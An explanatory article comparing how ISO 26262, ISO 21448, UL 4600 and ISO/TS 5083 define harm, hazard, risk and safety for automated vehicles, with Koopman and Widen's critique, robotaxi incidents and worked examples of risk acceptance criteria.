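# Risk, safety and safety goals for automated vehicles: the definitions of ISO 26262 and Philip Koopman

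## Automated vehicles and the standards that define their safety

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle that does all the driving itself, so nobody has to watch the road. The best-known kind is the robotaxi, which carries passengers through cities with no driver on board. Whether such a vehicle counts as safe depends on a few technical standards, above all ISO 26262, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for road vehicle electronics. Words in these standards often have narrower meanings than in ordinary speech. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* that engineers, regulators and the public can all agree that "safe" automated vehicles are important but mean quite different things by "safe".

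Suppose a robotaxi's software cannot interpret the traffic ahead on a narrow street, so the car stops in its lane because that is the surest way to avoid hitting anything. A fire engine comes up behind and cannot get past. The robotaxi has hit nobody, and every part of it has worked as its engineers intended. Did it behave safely?

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, report that San Francisco's emergency responders counted at least 55 incidents of robotaxis interfering with their work, a number that later rose to 74. Nobody had definitively shown that any of these incidents harmed a person. But delaying a fire engine endangers the people waiting for it, and a crew dealing with a stalled robotaxi has less attention for the fire.

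Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, originated UL 4600, a safety standard for vehicles without drivers. With William Widen of the University of Miami's law school, he argues that the definitions in ISO 26262 are inadequate for vehicles without a human driver, and he proposes others.

### What the automated driving system does

The ISO technical specification *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (ISO/TS 5083, 2025) defines an automated driving system as hardware and software that together can perform the entire "dynamic driving task" on a sustained basis. This task covers all the real-time work of driving in traffic, including steering, accelerating, braking, monitoring the surroundings and responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. It excludes choosing the destination and scheduling the trip. ISO allows parts of the system to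 be outside the vehicle.

SAE International, an engineering society, grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5, and the important division for safety is between levels 2 and 3. At level 2 the system steers and controls the speed, but a human driver has to watch the road constantly and correct the system's mistakes, so the driver is in effect one of the safety mechanisms. From level 3 upwards the system performs the whole driving task while it is engaged, and ISO uses the term "automated driving system" only for these levels.

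Levels 3 and 4 differ in who must respond when something fails or conditions change too much. A level 3 car has a "fallback-ready user", a qualified person who does not have to watch the road but must respond when the system requests intervention or has plainly failed. At level 4 the people inside are passengers with no role in operating the car, so the system must handle these situations itself. One person can change roles during a trip. In ISO's example, someone in the driver's seat of a car with a level 4 motorway feature is a driver before switching the feature on, a passenger while it runs and a driver again when leaving the motorway.

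A level 4 system that cannot carry on usually stops. ISO calls the result a "minimal risk condition", a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of an incident when a trip cannot or should not continue. The robotaxi in front of the fire engine has arguably reached this state. ISO's definition of an incident is fairly wide and includes any event that could have caused harm, so blocking a fire engine might well qualify. But a design team that considers only collisions would count the stop as a success.

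### The conditions the system is built for

Every automated driving system is designed to work only under certain operating conditions, such as particular roads, speeds, weather and times of day. These conditions are its operational design domain (ODD). A robotaxi's ODD might be the streets of one city at up to 60 km/h, except in heavy rain. A car can have several automated features, such as a motorway pilot and a valet parking function, each with its own ODD.

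Older approaches to safety also limit their claims to stated conditions, but they can usually rely on a person to enforce those limits. A pilot, for example, is supposed to keep the aircraft out of extreme weather. Koopman and Widen point out that in a driverless car this job falls by default to the automated system, which may have to refuse a trip that would leave the ODD and needs an acceptably safe response when an unforeseen event suddenly takes it outside the ODD. A claim that a vehicle is safe within its ODD therefore has limited value until someone has also shown that the vehicle stays there.

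Koopman and Widen describe a case in which the vehicles did have drivers. US regulators investigated at least 14 crashes, with 15 injuries and one death, in which cars using one driving automation system collided with emergency vehicles. In these crashes, people could use the system outside its ODD, and its checks on whether the driver was paying attention were weak. The recall that eventually followed was not based on any single reproducible defect.

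### Item, harm, hazard and hazardous event

The remaining terms are easier to follow with an example, in which a car fails to brake for a pedestrian who steps onto a crossing.

An analysis under ISO 26262 begins by defining the item, which is the thing to be analyzed. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) quotes the standard's definition of an item as a system, or combination of systems, that implements a function or part of a function at the vehicle level. At the crossing, the item could be the braking system alone or the whole automated driving system. Koopman and Widen take it to be the entire vehicle plus the infrastructure that supports it while it runs, though they concede that the standard allows other readings.

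The choice of what to include in the item affects which failures the engineers must address. In one example, a group of robotaxis became stranded, reportedly because a nearby concert had overloaded the mobile phone network. If the item is only the car, the network's failure is not a failure of the item, but if the item includes the communications link, the engineers are responsible for handling that failure.

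ISO 26262 defines harm as "physical injury or damage to the health of persons". The definition covers a pedestrian's broken leg but not a dented car or a dead dog.

ISO 26262 defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour" of the item. Malfunctioning behaviour means a failure, or any behaviour the item's designers did not intend. Here the hazard is the car's failure to slow down when it should. The restriction to malfunctioning behaviour is specific to this standard. *ISO 26262 용어*, a Korean glossary of the standard's terms, reproduces a note in which ISO defines a hazard more generally as a potential source of harm.

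A hazard does not cause harm by itself. For example, a car that briefly fails to brake on an empty road may simply roll a little further than it should. ISO 26262 therefore defines a hazardous event as the combination of a hazard and an operational situation, meaning a scenario that can occur during a vehicle's life. Failing to slow is a hazard, and failing to slow with a pedestrian on the crossing ahead is a hazardous event. Nolte and colleagues use a similar example to explain how harm occurs. When a car does not decelerate properly near a pedestrian, the danger stays latent until the two come together, and an injury results if nobody and nothing can then control the event.

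*Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2017) applied the vocabulary of the first edition of ISO 26262 to a vehicle with nobody on board. It found "hazard" and "malfunctioning behaviour" usable unchanged but "operational situation" and "hazardous event" vague. "Operational situation" blurs the difference between a situation and a scenario, and "hazardous event" contains the ambiguous word "event". The analysis used "operational scenario" and "hazardous scenario" instead.

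### Which standard covers which failure

An automated vehicle can fail to brake for a pedestrian for several reasons. A short circuit or a software defect may keep the brake command from reaching the wheels. Everything may work as built, but the camera cannot pick out a person in dark clothes at dusk. The specification may be at fault because its writers never considered a pedestrian who walks out from behind a stopped bus. Somebody may have hacked the car, or a brake pipe may have burst. The cause makes no difference to the pedestrian, but engineers sort failures by their source and have written a separate standard for most of them.

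| Standard | What it covers | At the pedestrian crossing |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (first edition 2011, second 2018) | Hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems | A fault stops the brake command |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Systems that work as built but fall short, through an incomplete specification or limited technical ability | The camera misses the pedestrian at dusk |
| UL 4600 | The safety case, a structured argument with evidence, for the whole automated vehicle | The maker has to argue that the overall risk is acceptable |
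| ISO/TS 5083 (April 2025) | Design, verification, validation and operation of automated driving systems at levels 3 and 4 | Guidance on building, testing and monitoring the system that should have braked |

Nolte and colleagues assign malicious attacks to ISO 21434, a cybersecurity standard. They assign mechanical failures, such as burst pipes, to the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards in the United States.

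ISO 26262 is the oldest of the four standards in the table. ISO adapted it from IEC 61508, a general standard for functional safety, which means safety from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. The first edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011), applied only to series production passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg. The second (2018) added trucks, buses and motorcycles but excludes mopeds. Its scope is still narrow, and it covers a battery fire, for example, only if malfunctioning electronics directly cause it. Koopman and Widen think the whole approach rests on an unstated assumption that a system will be safe if it perfectly carries out its design intent.

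ISO 21448 exists because that assumption is doubtful for any machine that has to perceive the world through sensors. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality" and widens the idea of a hazard from malfunction to any hazardous behaviour of the vehicle. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes UL 4600 as non-prescriptive, meaning that it requires the maker to build an evidence-based argument for safety but does not specify how to engineer the car.

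ISO/TS 5083 is the newest of these documents and deals most directly with automated driving. It replaced a 2020 technical report, ISO/TR 4804, and has 158 pages, including an annex on artificial intelligence. Its scope exempts every automated driving system that was already in operation or under development when it was published, so it does not cover a robotaxi fleet that was on the road in early 2025. ISO 26262 has a similar exemption for systems that predate each edition. ISO standards are voluntary, and a company has to follow one only where a law, a regulator or a customer requires it.

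### The state of revision

Two of these documents are about to change. By December 2025, ISO had marked ISO/TS 5083 for revision, and AUE/32/1, the BSI committee for the safety of vehicle electronics, expects drafting to start in February 2027.

The revision of ISO 26262 is much further along. The *Road vehicles* project record of DIN, the German standards body, dates the start of work on Part 1, the vocabulary, to 21 October 2024. On 14 October 2026 ISO opened a 12-week ballot on draft parts of a third edition, so voting runs into early January 2027. The ballot includes Part 5 on hardware, Part 8 on supporting processes and Part 10, the guidelines to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety*. British public comment on Parts 7, 8 and 9 opened the same day. UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted that the finished edition would not appear until some time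 in 2027, and the ballot is consistent with that.

It is unclear whether the ballot includes Part 1, the vocabulary. In July 2026 ISO still listed Part 1 as a working draft, on which comments had closed on 3 March. ISO listed Part 8 at the same stage in April, and Part 8 did go to the ballot, so Part 1 may have gone with it. No public source shows a changed definition of harm, hazard, risk or safety, so the 2018 wording stands. In August 2026 BSI's catalogue still listed ISO's 2018 vocabulary as current, though under review. The one visible change near these terms is the title of Part 3, which contains the hazard analysis. It was "Concept phase" in 2018 and is "Product development at the item level" in DIN's record of the new draft.

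### The chain from harm to safety

ISO 26262 reaches its definition of safety in four steps, each of which uses the one before:

1. Harm is physical injury or damage to the health of persons.
2. Risk combines the probability that harm occurs with the severity of that harm.
3. Unreasonable risk is risk that society's valid moral concepts make unacceptable in a given context.
4. Safety is the absence of unreasonable risk.

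ISO 21448 uses the ISO 26262 definitions of risk and safety unchanged, and ISO/TS 5083 copies the definition of harm word for word. UL 4600 defines risk in terms of "loss" rather than harm. Loss includes injury to or death of people and animals, as well as damage to property and the environment.

Whatever the first step leaves out is missing from the other three. The definition of hazard narrows the analysis further, because an engineer working to ISO 26262 looks only for harm that a malfunction could cause. The robotaxi that blocked the fire engine did not malfunction. It stopped as its designers intended, so the engineer would find no hazard and have no risk to assess. An engineer working to ISO 21448 could take the analysis further by treating the software's inability to interpret the street as a technical limitation, although Koopman and Widen observe that this standard is also mainly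 about crashes. Nothing in ISO 26262 requires the robotaxi's maker to consider the person in danger in a burning building several streets away.

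## Risk: the likelihood of harm and its severity

ISO 26262 defines risk as the combination of "the probability of occurrence of harm" and "the severity of ...". Severity is an estimate of how badly a hazardous event could hurt one or more people.

To apply this definition, an engineer needs to know which outcomes count as harm and how to combine probability with severity. ISO 26262 counts only injuries to people, but it gives no rule for combining the two.

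### Where the wording comes from

The wording is older than ISO 26262. Electropedia's *risk* (2013), an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), credits the same sentence to the 1999 edition of Guide 51, which ISO and the IEC publish for the committees that draft safety standards. The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), keeps the sentence and adds a note that the probability of harm depends on people's exposure to the danger, whether a hazardous event occurs, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. At the pedestrian crossing, these are the chances that someone is on the crossing, that the car then fails to brake, and that the pedestrian cannot jump clear.

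Guide 51 has a wider definition of harm that includes damage to property and the environment, but it lets a standard cover only harm to people, as ISO 26262 does. Koopman and Widen show in an appendix that other fields have chosen differently. ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices, uses the guide's wide definition. The British defence standard Def Stan 00-56 counts only harm to people but includes psychological injury. Both define risk in nearly the same words as ISO 26262, but because the standards count different harms, engineers can use the same formula and still find different risks in the same machine.

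### Combining probability and severity

FAME's *Risk* (2025), an entry in a taxonomy for automated mobility, gives the ISO 26262 definition as the "current consensus". But the word "combination" in that definition is vague. The lexicon of OPSS, the British product safety regulator, has an equally vague definition of risk as "a function of" the level of a hazard and the likelihood that it will cause harm.

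The most familiar way to combine the two is to multiply them. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a textbook chapter, defines risk as the probability of an undesired event multiplied by its consequences. If several outcomes are possible, one multiplies the probability of each by its consequences and adds up the results:

R = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

Here p₁ is the yearly probability of the first outcome, x₁ is the damage it does, and so on. Suppose a fleet has a 10% chance each year of a crash that kills one person and a 1% chance of a crash that kills five. Its risk is 0.1 × 1 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.15 deaths a year. This is an expected value, the average number of deaths per year over a very long time.

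Multiplying likelihood by severity satisfies ISO's definition, but so would other ways of combining them. TU Delft reproduces Vlek's 1996 list of eleven formal definitions of risk from the social sciences. One is a weighted sum of the expected damage and its variance, which measures how widely the possible results spread. By that rule, a small chance of a terrible outcome counts as riskier than frequent small losses with the same average.

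In the lecture slides *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, Koopman (2025) defines "classical risk" loosely, as a "combination of probability and severity". He then questions whether safety is just the "net minimization of the sum of risks", and leaves one equation unsolved: "Near zero probability * catastrophic consequence = ???"

### One death or a thousand deaths

If each of a company's 1,000 robotaxis has an independent one-in-a-million chance per year of a fault that kills one person, the fleet has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing somebody in a given year.

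Suppose instead that all the cars share a hidden software fault. Each year there is a one-in-a-million chance that the fault makes every car fail on the same day and that each car kills one person.

| | Independent faults | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of any deaths in a year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Deaths if it happens | 1 (almost always) | 1,000 |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.001 | 0.001 |
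| Variance | about 0.001 | about 1 |

The product is the same in both cases, so the two fleets have the same average toll in the long run and may be equally bad. But a thousand deaths in one day would overwhelm a city's hospitals, unlike a single death, and people who have only the figure 0.001 cannot discuss that difference.

The company is also more likely to discover an error in the estimate for independent faults than in the one for the shared fault. Suppose the true probabilities are 100 times higher than the engineers estimated. With independent faults, the fleet would have about a 63% chance of causing at least one death within ten years, so the company would probably find out. With the shared fault, that chance would be only about 0.1%, so the company would learn almost nothing about the fault from a decade without deaths.

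Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, called "probability times consequence" a misleading definition of risk for much the same reason. The definition equates a rare, very damaging scenario with a common, mildly damaging one. They preferred "probability and consequence", and defined risk as the complete list of scenarios, each with its probability and its damage. The list can be drawn as a curve that shows, for every level of damage, the probability of at least that much. For the fleet with independent faults, the curve starts at 1 in 1,000 for one death and drops almost to zero beyond that. For the fleet with the shared fault, it starts at 1 in 1,000,000 and stays there up to a thousand deaths. Engineers have used curves of this kind for nuclear plants since the 1960s.

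They wrote that "a single number is not a big enough concept" for risk, and they thought that even one curve was too little. They use "probability" for a measure of someone's state of knowledge and "frequency" for what one can count in repeated trials. Their example is a man in Los Angeles who had a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said that reaching in was no risk, but the people who had put the snake there knew it was dangerous. The one-in-a-million figure for the shared fault is likewise somebody's degree of belief, since nobody has watched the fleet for a million years. An engineer who had just found the bug would give a very different figure.

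ISO 26262 does not distinguish the two fleets either. Its severity classes run from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries), according to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018). S3 is the highest class, so it covers both one death and a thousand. The standard also has engineers identify hazards at the level of the vehicle. An analysis of one car cannot reveal the difference between the fleets, because each car in the example has a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone whichever kind of fault it has.

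ISO 26262 never requires anyone to calculate a figure like 0.001. Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024) point out in *Risk Management Core* that engineers go straight from classes for severity, exposure and controllability to an ASIL, the grade that sets how strictly they must work. The standard does not quantify how much the resulting measures reduce risk. This was tolerable for ordinary cars because the industry knew from long experience that the measures were adequate. Salem and colleagues argue that nobody has comparable experience with automated vehicles, so manufacturers should calculate the risk explicitly before and after they add safety measures.

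### Scenarios missing from the list

Even a full list of scenarios covers only those somebody thought of. Critics made this complaint about a large American study of reactor safety. Kaplan and Garrick respond by adding a category, "other", for all unlisted scenarios and estimating its probability as they would for a listed scenario. The estimate can always start from the fact that nothing in this category has happened yet.

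This matters more for a car in city traffic than for a reactor, because so many different things can happen on a street. Koopman and Widen worry about a "heavy-tailed" distribution, in which many hazards are each extremely rare. Suppose there are 10,000 situations that the designers never considered, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of leading to a death. Together they add 0.01 expected deaths a year, ten times the figure for the fleet above, although none of them alone would seem worth an engineer's time.

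According to Koopman and Widen, ISO 21448 presumes that designers can find enough of the dangerous situations before release, though it allows for improvements afterwards. UL 4600 assumes that considerable uncertainty may remain at release, and requires the maker to keep measuring safety on the road and correcting problems.

### Three definitions side by side

UL 4600 and Koopman and Widen keep the general shape of the ISO 26262 definition but change what goes into it.

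| | ISO 26262 | UL 4600 | Koopman and Widen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of | harm | a loss event | a loss, or a pattern of losses |
| Weighted by | severity of the harm | severity of the loss event | importance of the consequences to stakeholders |
| Outcomes that count | injury to people | injury to or death of people or animals, damage to property or the environment | all of these, plus damage to the vehicle itself and "negative societal externalities" |

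Negative externalities are harmful effects on outsiders, such as the people stuck behind a stalled robotaxi. Stakeholders are everyone with an interest in the outcome, including other road users, emergency crews and regulators.

UL 4600 also strongly recommends adding up the risks of the whole vehicle. ISO 26262 does not explicitly require this, and carmakers usually check each hazard separately.

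In the notes to their definition, Koopman and Widen treat risk as more than the simple product of likelihood and severity. A consequence can be so serious that it overrides everything else, however improbable it is. Ten similar losses may matter more than ten times as much as one, because the importance of a pattern need not be proportional to the number of losses in it. A loss also counts regardless of who is to blame for it.

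Most of this matters only if the three definitions give different answers in practice, and they do in at least three kinds of case.

#### A software fault that strikes a whole fleet

ISO 26262 covers software defects, which are malfunctions by its definition. But as the example with 1,000 robotaxis showed, analyzing each vehicle separately does not account for the vehicles failing together.

UL 4600's definition of risk allows the maker to list the simultaneous failure of the whole fleet as a single loss event that kills a thousand people, but does not require it. If the maker then adds up all the expected losses, this event again contributes 0.001 deaths a year and is no longer visible in the total.

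Koopman and Widen explicitly include "correlated loss events". Their examples include robotaxis that were stranded together when a concert reportedly overloaded the phone network. They also ask what would happen if an earthquake cut communications or the power to traffic signals. Presumably many cars would stop at once while ambulances needed the streets.

US regulators also pay attention to patterns. Koopman cites a federal investigation of Tesla cars that covered 956 crashes and 29 deaths and was followed by a recall. The case only partly supports his definition, because the crashes were spread over time rather than simultaneous and the cars had drivers. But it shows that a regulator can object to a pattern even without one catastrophic event. His definition still gives no rule for how much worse a thousand simultaneous deaths are than a thousand separate ones, so somebody has to make that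 judgement.

#### Harm that falls on one group

Koopman and Widen imagine automated vehicles that halve the number of road deaths but double the number of pedestrians killed. In a region where 1,000 people die on the roads each year, 200 of them pedestrians, such vehicles would cut total deaths to 500 but raise pedestrian deaths to 400. Deaths among everyone else would fall from 800 to 100.

Any measure that adds up deaths shows the risk halved, but a person who mostly walks is in twice as much danger as before. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen call this risk transfer and want developers to avoid it even where the net risk falls.

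Under the definitions in ISO 26262 and UL 4600, an injury to a pedestrian counts the same as an equally severe injury to a passenger. That seems fair for a single crash, but neither definition addresses who bears the total harm. Koopman and Widen include "inequitable loss patterns" in the scope of risk, so the extra 200 pedestrian deaths would count as a problem in themselves.

One could also do this without a new definition. Kaplan and Garrick let damage have several dimensions, each with its own probabilities. Their example is a table for a rail shipment of spent nuclear fuel, which gives the chance that at least a certain number of people receive at least a certain dose of radiation. A developer could likewise count pedestrian deaths and occupant deaths separately. This would show the shift between the two groups, but not whether the trade was acceptable.

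The real evidence that harm is concentrated is weaker than the thought experiment. Of the 74 robotaxi incidents that San Francisco's fire department reported, 11 took place in or near the Tenderloin, a small and poor district. Koopman adds that two well-known robotaxi accidents, a collision with a fire truck and the dragging of a pedestrian, happened at its edge. However, the Tenderloin is also one of the busiest places in the United States for emergency calls, so robotaxis would get in the way of fire engines more often there even if they drove the same everywhere. To show that robotaxis were worse in the Tenderloin, one would need a rate, such as incidents per emergency call, and not just a count.

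Still, the reason the incidents cluster may not matter much to the people who live there. If more of the delays happen to them, they bear more of the risk.

#### A blocked ambulance and no provable injury

Suppose a robotaxi stops in front of an ambulance, which reaches its patient four minutes late, and the patient survives. Did the robotaxi create a risk?

In the slides of a talk, Koopman (2024) asked the same question about an event of August 2023: "Nobody was hurt. Does that make this safe?" By any of the three definitions the answer is no, because risk concerns what could have happened. The absence of proven injuries in San Francisco is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because a clean record can be likely even when the danger is real. If each of the 74 incidents had a 1 in 500 chance of causing a death, a figure invented for illustration, the expected number of deaths would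 be about 0.15, and there would be an 86% chance that nobody died.

The definition of risk in ISO 26262 does not exclude the ambulance case, because a patient who might die is a person who might suffer harm. The standard's definition of hazard excludes it, as it did the fire engine case.

UL 4600 is not limited to malfunctions. Under it, a delayed fire engine would count for more than a delayed ambulance, because a house that burns down is a loss even if everyone gets out. But the delay itself is not on its list of losses, so the engineer still has to estimate how often a delay leads to death, injury or damage. Koopman asks how a design team is supposed to assign a consequence to blocking a fire truck. The consequence depends on where the fire is and how close the next engine is, and the team knows neither. The 1 in 500 above could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

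Koopman and Widen count a blocked emergency vehicle as a loss in itself, a burden that the car imposes on society. They therefore don't have to estimate how many deaths might have been prevented, and blocked vehicles are much easier to count than such deaths.

The drawback of this definition is that it counts many things as losses. A robotaxi that holds up a bus also causes a loss to outsiders, and so does one that drives irritatingly slowly. The definition distinguishes these from the ambulance case only by their importance to stakeholders, and Koopman and Widen accept that some losses might get a very low severity in some fields.

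### Does risk need a new definition?

Nolte and colleagues agree that safety should cover more than physical injury, and they welcome the reference to stakeholders. But they consider the new definition of risk mostly unnecessary, because older definitions already allow wider harms. ISO 31000, a general standard for risk management, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". If one of a city's objectives is that ambulances arrive quickly, anything that might delay them is already a risk under this definition.

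They argue that even the Guide 51 formula would be adequate if harm were defined more broadly. They propose defining harm as the violation of a stakeholder's values, such as physical wellbeing, mobility or legality. Blocking the ambulance would then count as harm because it violates something people value. Salem and colleagues, several of whom also worked on this critique, similarly leave "harm" open in their framework so that different groups can define it.

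Nolte and colleagues also object to the word "loss". They write that it "mainly shifts complexity in the terminology", because it describes the effects of a harm instead of the harm itself. For example, public anger about stalled robotaxis would be an externality on Koopman and Widen's list, but Nolte and colleagues see it as a symptom of the underlying harm, which is that the cars violated values people care about.

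This point has some merit. Koopman and Widen knew of a wide definition of risk, since the appendix to their preprint quotes a 2023 survey of safety terms whose recommended definition begins with the ISO 31000 phrase. The conference version, which Nolte and colleagues cite, has no appendix. Koopman and Widen do not discuss whether the survey's definition would have served their purpose. It is also not obvious that "violated values" and "importance to stakeholders" would lead to different decisions about any particular car.

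Koopman and Widen had anticipated the suggestion that one could simply read the existing terms more broadly. They argue that a company that mainly wants to comply with a standard has a strong incentive to choose the reading of each definition that is cheapest to comply with, and that engineers who favour a broader reading would lose the argument inside the company. Koopman and Widen conclude that a standard should state its meaning outright and not depend on separate guidance on interpretation.

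They give no example of a company doing this with the word "risk". Their closest example is about a German ethics commission, which proposed in 2017 that automated vehicles should cause less harm overall than human drivers. The commission also proposed other restrictions, including a ban on choosing victims by personal characteristics in an unavoidable crash. They report that industry discussions typically focus on the overall comparison with human drivers. This fits their suspicion, although the comparison may also be popular because it is the easiest to measure.

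The dispute is easier to settle for ISO 26262. The objection that older definitions already allow wider harms is true of ISO 31000 and Guide 51, but ISO 26262 uses Guide 51's formula for risk and limits harm to injury to persons. Damage such as a burnt house is therefore excluded, however broadly "risk" is read. Including it would require changing a definition, and whether to widen "harm" or replace it with "loss" seems secondary.

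The argument about incentives also applies to Koopman and Widen's replacement definition. A company that wants to comply cheaply could decide that its stakeholders are its customers and investors, and that ambulance delays matter little to them. Baruch Fischhoff, Stephen Watson and Chris Hope called the definition of risk "inherently controversial" in *Defining Risk* (1984), one of the works that Nolte and colleagues rely on. Koopman and Widen's wording makes that controversy explicit, but it will constrain a company only if someone outside the company has a say in who the stakeholders are.

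## Unreasonable risk: where the line is drawn

ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and unreasonable risk as "risk judged to be unacceptable in a certain context according to valid ...". A car can therefore be safe and still kill people, as long as society accepts the risk. The standard gives no figure for how much risk is acceptable, and each part of the definition is open to interpretation.

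### The judge, the context and the moral concepts

The definition does not specify who judges whether a risk is unreasonable. A regulator, a court or the public could claim that role, but the manufacturer has to judge first because it chooses whether to release the car. UL 4600 is more explicit about this. Koopman and Widen summarize its definition of "safe" as an acceptable remaining risk "as defined by the safety case", and the company normally writes the safety case. In the lecture slides *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman (2023) ranks who decides on deployment, and on what basis, as the most important ethical issue for these vehicles. He complains of "missing independent technical oversight" and heavy pressure to deploy.

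Salem and colleagues take the "context" to be partly the market, so a manufacturer has to respect the moral concepts of the place where it sells the car. The context could also include the purpose of a trip. Most people accept an ambulance going through a red light but would not accept it from a robotaxi hurrying to its next customer. Nolte and colleagues say that the public tolerates some risks when it sees enough benefit in them, and that its tolerance can depend on how professionals talk about the risk. A car could therefore become acceptable or unacceptable even if the car and its crash rate stayed the same.

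"Societal" presumably rules out the private opinion of an engineer or a company. "Valid" is harder to interpret, because people in one society often disagree. Koopman and Widen imagine a car that rolls through stop signs whenever it finds the junction clear, and a study showing that this prevents rear-end collisions and improves safety overall. Someone who cares only about the number of people hurt would call the risk reasonable, but someone who thinks a company must not program a machine to break traffic law would not. Koopman and Widen expect the second view to win, but both are moral concepts that many people hold.

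Carmakers could mostly avoid these questions while a person was driving. Salem and colleagues explain that a driver can overrule a typical assistance system, and that other systems act only when no human could still control the car. Human driving ability therefore served as a stand-in for the accepted level of risk. When the car drives itself, someone has to set that level explicitly.

### Absolute and relative safety

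Nolte and colleagues distinguish absolute safety, which means no risk at all, from relative safety, which means risk below some threshold. The word "unreasonable" makes ISO 26262's definition relative.

Engineers know that complex machines sometimes fail, so they assume that safety is relative, but other people may not. The Cambridge Dictionary, which Nolte and colleagues quote, describes safety as a state in which one is "not in danger or at risk". A company that calls its robotaxis safe may therefore mean that the remaining risk is acceptable, while passengers take it to mean that nothing can happen to them.

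No car in traffic can be absolutely safe, because its designers cannot foresee every situation on a public road. A car could avoid all risk only by not driving. Even less extreme caution can make a car much less useful, for example if it slows to walking pace beside every parked van. Nolte and colleagues conclude that developers have to balance safety against mobility, and that rules written with absolute safety in mind could leave developers in legal doubt or keep the technology off the road.

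### Four rationales for the line

ISO 21448 goes further than ISO 26262 here by requiring the developer to specify an acceptance criterion, the level of remaining risk below which the system is acceptable. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) lists four rationales from the standard that a developer can base this criterion on.

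| Rationale | Rule | What the developer compares the car with |
|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | The automated vehicle causes no more harm overall than comparable human driving | Human drivers |
| "Globally at least as good" (GAMAB, from the French) | A new system is at least as safe as the one it replaces or joins | An existing system |
| Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) | A new system adds very little to the risk of death that people already face | The lowest death rate of any age group |
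| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | The developer keeps reducing risk until a further reduction would cost far too much | The cost of the next improvement |

#### Positive risk balance

This rationale sounds simple, but the developer still has to choose which human drivers to compare with and which harms to count.

Koopman's slides show how much the first choice matters. In 2019 the United States had 1.11 road deaths per 100 million miles. The rate was 0.86 in urban areas and 1.65 in rural ones, and it ranged from 0.51 in Massachusetts to 1.73 in South Carolina. A robotaxi fleet with a rate of 1.0 would have been safer than the national average, less safe than the urban average, and about twice as deadly as traffic in Massachusetts. The national average also includes drunk drivers, who were involved in 28% of fatal crashes, and old cars without modern safety equipment. In *How Safe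 Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman considers it unfair to compare a new robotaxi on good roads with that whole population.

For the second choice, *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) proposes that the system must have a lower injury rate than human drivers at every level of severity. Its example is a system for driving in traffic jams, where it assumes that human drivers cause 750 slight injuries, 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths per billion hours. If the system caused 500 slight injuries, 100 severe injuries and 12 deaths in the same time, it would pass a test based on total casualties, which would fall from 900 to 612, but it would fail the proposed test because it would cause two more deaths.

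Even the stricter version does not account for who gets hurt, so the vehicles in Koopman and Widen's thought experiment, which halve road deaths overall but double pedestrian deaths, could meet it. A past record is also limited evidence about the next software release, because one bad update can remove the safety advantage.

#### Globally at least as good

GAMAB closely resembles positive risk balance, and Koopman even gives a human driver as an example of the existing system. The two can differ once something better than a human driver is available. If a city already has a robotaxi service five times safer than its human drivers, a second company could satisfy positive risk balance with a much less safe car, but GAMAB might require that car to be as safe as the first company's.

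The comparison depends on which existing system the developer picks, and the developer has an incentive to pick a bad one. A robotaxi that replaces bus journeys should arguably be compared with the bus, which is far safer than a car. The word "globally" is also a problem, because it allows a system to be worse in some respects if it is better in others.

#### Minimum endogenous mortality

MEM limits how much a new technical system may add to the risk of death people already face. In the conventional figures, which come from European railway engineering, children between about 5 and 15 have the lowest death rate of any age group, roughly 2 in 10,000 a year. A new system may add at most a twentieth of that, or 1 in 100,000 a year.

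This is a strict limit for a technology that everybody uses. By Koopman's figures, 11 in 100,000 Americans died on the roads in 2019, about eleven times the limit. If automated vehicles replaced every car, they would have to cut road deaths by about 90% to meet it.

The limit is very loose for a small fleet. Suppose that 1,000 robotaxis each drive 50,000 miles a year in a city of a million people, and that they kill ten people per 100 million miles, around ten times the human rate. They would cause five deaths a year, or 0.5 per 100,000 residents, which is well within the limit. MEM limits the danger to the average resident, which stays low while robotaxis are rare, even if they drive badly.

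#### As low as reasonably practicable

ALARP does not require a comparison with human drivers. Suppose a $500 sensor, fitted to 10,000 cars, would prevent one death over the cars' lifetimes. That is $5 million per life, which most people would probably call practicable. If the sensor cost $50,000, the figure would be $500 million per life, and a developer could reasonably refuse. An advantage of this approach is that a company whose cars are already safer than human drivers must still make cheap improvements.

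ALARP's weakness is that it sets no fixed level of risk, so a dangerous car could pass if every available improvement were extremely expensive. Somebody also has to decide how much a prevented death is worth. According to *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), engineers applying ALARP need both a way to control the risk and an expected level to reach. ISO 26262 provides both for faults in hardware and software. For a system that works as built but misjudges traffic, the review found no effective way to estimate the risk, partly because automated vehicles drive differently from people and data on human driving may not apply to them.

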